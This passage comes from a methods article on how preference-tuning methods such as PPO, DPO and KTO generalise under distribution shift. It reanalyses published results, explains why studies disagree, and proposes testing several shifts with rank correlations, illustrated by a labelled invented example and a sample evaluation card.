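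The table gives scores out of 100 at a temperature of 1, first on the source and then averaged over two targets. For factuality, conciseness and diversity, the targets are AlpacaEval and the sequential instructions that Kirk and colleagues wrote. For the other two qualities, the targets are BeaverTails and DataAdvisor.

| Method | Factuality | Conciseness | Diversity | Safety | Proactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
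| SFT | 74 → 68 | 61 → 53 | 47 → 52 | 86 → 50 | 54 → 5 |
| Best-of-N | 76 → 73 | 51 → 35 | 47 → 51 | 94 → 60 | 75 → 12 |
| PPO | 78 → 67 | 62 → 56 | 48 → 52 | 96 → 92 | 67 → 39 |
| DPO | 77 → 76 | 43 → 28 | 47 → 51 | 97 → 95 | 94 → 69 |
| KTO | 80 → 76 | 40 → 35 | 46 → 50 | 98 → 79 | 86 → 30 |
| ORPO | 78 → 72 | 62 → 49 | 49 → 53 | 93 → 70 | 73 → 21 |

Janiak and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are the most robust in factuality, that PPO and DPO are the safest, and that no method is best at everything. The table supports all three conclusions. It doesn't support their claim that SFT generalises worst in factuality, because PPO has both the lowest target score and the largest drop. The evidence on PPO is also inconsistent. At a temperature of 0.1, one of the paper's tables puts its factuality on AlpacaEval at 58.9%, which is last place, and another puts it at 65.7%, a close second.

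Some of the drops come from the reference answers, which Llama-3.1-70B wrote for both sets of harmful requests and people then corrected. DataAdvisor's reference answers are especially detailed, so a fall in proactivity from 54 to 5 may partly reflect comparison with stronger answers. Llama-3.1-70B was also the judge, and may have been biased towards its own style.

The study's third target for ordinary requests was Reddit summarisation. DPO and KTO scored about 53% for conciseness there, no better than SFT, PPO or ORPO. Janiak and colleagues say that DPO and KTO did exceptionally well because these scores were 10 and 13 points higher than on the source, but they improved so much only because their responses on the source had been long-winded. The factuality gap for summarisation is harder still to interpret, since a separate classifier scored the summaries and the LLM judge scored the source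 responses.

The paper also measured how similar each test set's prompts were to the SFT prompts. The sequential instructions scored 0.150, slightly above the in-distribution test set's 0.134, while AlpacaEval scored 0.079. Kirk and colleagues had placed the sequential set further out of distribution than AlpacaEval, so this measure reverses the order of the two sets. Janiak and colleagues describe the sequential set as harder rather than different in wording.

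### Published verdicts on the same methods

Studies that compare the same methods often use different definitions of shift. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, name the lack of standard definitions as an obstacle to comparing results. For example, in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) study the shift between the preference data and the model's own responses. Suppose the data contain only one comparison, in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$, and a third response $y_3$ is possible. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once $y_2$ has zero probability, even if the policy then writes $y_3$ 90% of the time. PPO's KL penalty rules this out if the reference policy never writes $y_3$. In a small simulation with eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of one response that the data didn't cover from 0.11 to 0.23.

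*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same argument and reports GPT-4's judgments on a dialogue dataset. *Improving the Language Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) compare reinforcement learning with SFT on tasks that have correct answers, so they are only indirect evidence about preference tuning.

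| Methods | Study | Shift | Measure | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, PPO | Rafailov and colleagues | Reddit to news | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | DPO ahead by 10 points |
| DPO, PPO | Karouzos and colleagues, Llama | Reddit to news | Win rate, judged by GPT-5-nano | PPO ahead by 1.6 points |
| DPO, PPO | Karouzos and colleagues, Llama | Reddit to news | Gap | PPO ahead: −15 against 32 points |
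| DPO, PPO | Karouzos and colleagues, OLMo | Reddit to news | Gap | DPO ahead: −1 against 7 points |
| DPO, PPO | Janiak and colleagues | AlpacaFarm to AlpacaEval | Factuality | DPO ahead by 7 points |
| DPO, PPO | Janiak and colleagues | AlpacaFarm to AlpacaEval | Conciseness | PPO ahead by 31 points |
| DPO, PPO | Xu, Fu and colleagues | Preference data to the model's own responses | Dialogue and code tests | PPO ahead on all |
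| DPO, PPO | *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* | Preference data to the model's own responses | GPT-4's verdicts | PPO 42, DPO 30, ties 28 |
| RLHF, SFT | Kirk and colleagues | Reddit to news | Win rate | RLHF ahead |
| RLHF, SFT | Kirk and colleagues | Reddit to news | Gap | About equal |
| RLHF, SFT | Janiak and colleagues | AlpacaFarm to AlpacaEval | Factuality | SFT ahead by 1.6 points |
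| RLHF, SFT | Janiak and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF to BeaverTails | Harmful answers | RLHF ahead by 40 points |
| PPO, SFT | *Improving the Language Understanding Capabilities* | Language tasks to new instructions | Accuracy | PPO 39%, SFT under 1% |
| RL, SFT | *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* | Reasoning tasks to CommonsenseQA | Accuracy | Best SFT checkpoint 81%, RL 69%, last SFT checkpoint 62% |
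| Explicit and implicit reward models | Lin and colleagues | Several at once | Accuracy on pairs | Explicit ahead |

### Why the verdicts disagree

**The shift.** The reversal between BeaverTails and DataAdvisor is the clearest case, since nothing else of importance changed.

The choice of measure explains several disagreements within single studies. For example, among the five preference-tuned Llama models that Karouzos and colleagues trained only on Reddit, DPO has the worst gap but nearly the best news score. It can also matter whether a study scores the policy's responses or its judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found little or no correlation between how accurately a DPO model ranks pairs and how often its responses win. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a positive correlation for ordinary reward models,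 but equally accurate ones could still lead to different results.

Janiak and colleagues compared two judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on responses from another base model, Qwen2. The judges agreed on more than 99% of safety verdicts but only 35% to 40% of conciseness verdicts. Human experts agreed with the main judge on 63% of conciseness verdicts, but on responses from models outside the comparison. The safety rankings therefore deserve more trust than the conciseness rankings.

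The ranking of preference-tuning methods can depend on the base model. On LLaMA-7B, DPO gave fewer harmful answers than KTO on both targets. On Qwen2, KTO gave harmful answers to about 16% of requests and DPO to 42%. Janiak and colleagues describe their trade-offs as consistent across the two models, but the ranking of DPO and KTO on harmful answers reversed.

The result can depend on the training settings and the choice of checkpoint as well as on the shift. Xu, Fu and colleagues attribute PPO's best results to large batches, normalised advantages and a slowly updated reference model, so a study without these may be testing a weaker PPO. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, reinforcement learning beats the last SFT checkpoint but not the best one, although finding the best one requires target data.

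The disagreement between the first two rows of the table is the hardest to explain. Both studies moved from Reddit posts to the same news dataset, yet DPO led by 10 points in the first study and trailed by 1.6 in the second. The base model, judge and training settings all differ, and neither study reports repeated training runs, so the evidence isn't enough to identify the cause. Kirk and colleagues' results for RLHF also differ from Janiak and colleagues' factuality results. Both studies used LLaMA-7B and AlpacaEval, but with different measures, judges and preference data.

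Anyone with both sets of saved responses could settle part of this without any new training by having one judge score them all on the same measure. Any remaining disagreement would have to come from the models or from chance.

### Testing several shifts

An evaluator can find out how much a finding depends on the shift in six steps.

1. List the candidate shifts before running anything, with a reason for each and the measure that will decide the comparison.
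2. Run as many as the budget allows. If some have to go, choose between them by how plausible they are in use, or at random.
3. Report every shift that was run, including any that caused no drop.
4. Rank the methods on each shift and compare the rankings with Kendall's tau.
5. Report each method's mean and its worst result.
6. Repeat the comparison with each shift left out in turn.

Kendall's tau counts the pairs of methods that two rankings put in the same order, $C$, and the pairs they put in opposite orders, $D$. If there are no ties,

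$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. It can also compare rankings from different base models or measures. Ranked by their gaps on news, the five preference-tuned Llama models are in the order PPO, GRPO, ORPO, KTO, DPO. For OLMo, the order is DPO, KTO, PPO, GRPO, ORPO. The two rankings agree on three pairs of methods and disagree on seven, so tau is −0.4. Comparing Llama's ranking by gap with its ranking by news score gives a tau of 0.4. Tau counts a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 20, so the evaluator should also show the scores.

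Researchers differ over how to summarize results across shifts. According to Yu and colleagues, evaluations on image datasets usually focus on the worst group when the dataset is built around unequal subgroups, and on the average when it is built around separate domains. Reporting both adds only one column to the results table. If some shifts are more common in use than others, the average should be weighted to reflect that.

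Adding prompts from one target doesn't make up for testing only one shift. Suppose method A's lead over B varies between plausible targets with a standard deviation $s_{\text{target}}$, and between prompts within a target with a standard deviation $s_{\text{prompt}}$. With $k$ randomly chosen targets and $n$ prompts from each, the standard error of A's average lead is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{target}}^2}{k} + \frac{s_{\text{prompt}}^2}{k\,n}}$$

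Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. Suppose $s_{\text{target}}$ is 6 points and $s_{\text{prompt}}$ is 71 points, a typical value when A and B get different verdicts on half the prompts. The standard error is 6.1 points with 5,000 prompts from one target, but 3.5 points with 200 prompts from each of five targets, which requires a fifth as much judging. Five news websites wouldn't give the same benefit, because they would probably all favour the same method.

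### An invented example

The table below gives invented win rates, in per cent, for three summarisers under five shifts. All three were tuned on English forum posts, one each with methods A, B and C.

| Shift | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 56 | 60 | 55 |
| Product reviews | 58 | 61 | 56 |
| Meeting notes | 55 | 57 | 54 |
| Very long posts | 57 | 59 | 56 |
| Posts in Spanish | 54 | 38 | 52 |
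| **Mean of all five** | **56.0** | 55.0 | 54.6 |
| **Worst** | **54** | 38 | 52 |
| **Mean without Spanish** | 56.5 | **59.3** | 55.3 |

A has the best mean and the best worst case. Leaving out any of the first four shifts keeps A in first place, but leaving out Spanish puts B almost 3 points ahead. Tau is 1 between any two of the English shifts and −1/3 between Spanish and each of the others.

The finding to report is that B is better in English and much worse in Spanish. Declaring A the most robust method would hide this, and so would dropping Spanish as an outlier after seeing the results. If the evaluator knows the mix of languages in use, they can also say which method suits it better. B leads by 2.75 points on average in English and trails by 16 in Spanish, so it is the better choice as long as Spanish posts make up less than about 15% of use.

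### When the source score predicts the target score

If a model's source score determined its target score, the methods would rank the same way on every target, and the choice of shift would hardly matter. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found something close to this for image models. They trained more than 3,000 models in all, tested them on source and target images, and fitted a line:

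$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy})$$

The probit function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. It spreads out accuracies near 100%, where a gain of one point is harder to achieve. The line explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on satellite photos from later years. In tests on several datasets, changing a model's settings, its training time or the amount of source data moved the model along the line but rarely off it.

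The pattern had exceptions. On tumour images, models with 95% accuracy on the source hospitals scored between 50% (chance) and 95% at a new hospital. Adding random noise to images also weakened the pattern. For wildlife photos, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, and splitting the source photos differently weakened the pattern.

Language models follow the pattern less reliably. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from two families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested checkpoints on seven other datasets, the targets. They predicted each checkpoint's score on each target from its score on the source data, and checked whether checkpoints that beat the prediction on one target also tended to beat it on another. The correlation was sometimes positive and sometimes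 negative, depending on both the model and the pair of targets. One 30-billion-parameter model scored 86.0% on one target and 49.7%, about chance, on another. They conclude that a fair evaluation needs several targets.

Nobody seems to have tested the line directly on preference-tuned models. The scores from Karouzos and colleagues allow a rough check, using untuned Llama and the nine versions trained only on Reddit data. In a reanalysis of these ten models, the probit of the Reddit win rate explains only about 11% of the variation in the probit of the news win rate. The untuned model and the PPO model are less than a point apart on Reddit but almost 44 points apart on news. Ten models and one target are too few to settle the matter, and a win rate depends on its references in a way that accuracy doesn't. Still, the result doesn't support choosing a preference-tuned model by its source score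 alone.

### A completed card and justification

The hypothetical electronics retailer from earlier wants to know whether its support assistant will keep working well in an ordinary month. The first five rows of this completed card come from *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, and the rest cover what the original card leaves out.

| Field | Entry for the October test |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Practical |
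| Generalisation type | Across domains (later chats from the same shop) |
| Shift type | Covariate: agents who re-ranked 200 old pairs in October changed their minds no more often than in a repeat after three days |
| Shift source | Naturally occurring |
| Shift locus | Between finetuning data and its test data |
| Stages that never used the target | SFT and preference tuning |
| Response writers | The assistant, compared with the agents' own replies |
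| Judges | The same agents as for the source, with the same instructions |
| Size of the shift | A classifier tells October from September chats with an AUROC of 0.58, against 0.55 to 0.61 for earlier neighbouring months |
| Other shifts run | Four, all reported |

The justification could read as follows:

> We tested whether the assistant would win at least 55% of comparisons with our agents' replies in an ordinary month. The target is a random sample of 1,600 chats from October, the first month after the training data end. We chose October before training and used no October chats to select a model. October differs from September about as much as earlier neighbouring months differed from each other. The assistant won 60% of comparisons (95% interval 58% to 62%), compared with 61% on the source data. On the four other shifts we had listed in advance, it won 57% with December's share of delivery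 complaints, 58% with new customers, 56% on newly launched products and 49% in our second country. We therefore support a launch at home, but not yet abroad. We estimated the December figure by reweighting ordinary complaints, so we will test again on real December chats.

The 49% figure makes this justification more believable, but readers would not see it if the retailer reported only its best test.

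### Questions for a reviewer

- What claim does the shift support, and would a different shift suit it better?
- Who chose the target, and had they already seen any model's results on it?
- Which other shifts did the evaluators consider or run, and where are the results?
- Does the winner change if one shift is left out, or if the gap replaces the target score?
- Did the references, the judge or the judge's instructions change along with the prompts?
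- How large was the gap before tuning?
- How many training runs and base models does the ranking rest on?
- Does the conclusion name the shifts tested, or does it claim robustness in general?
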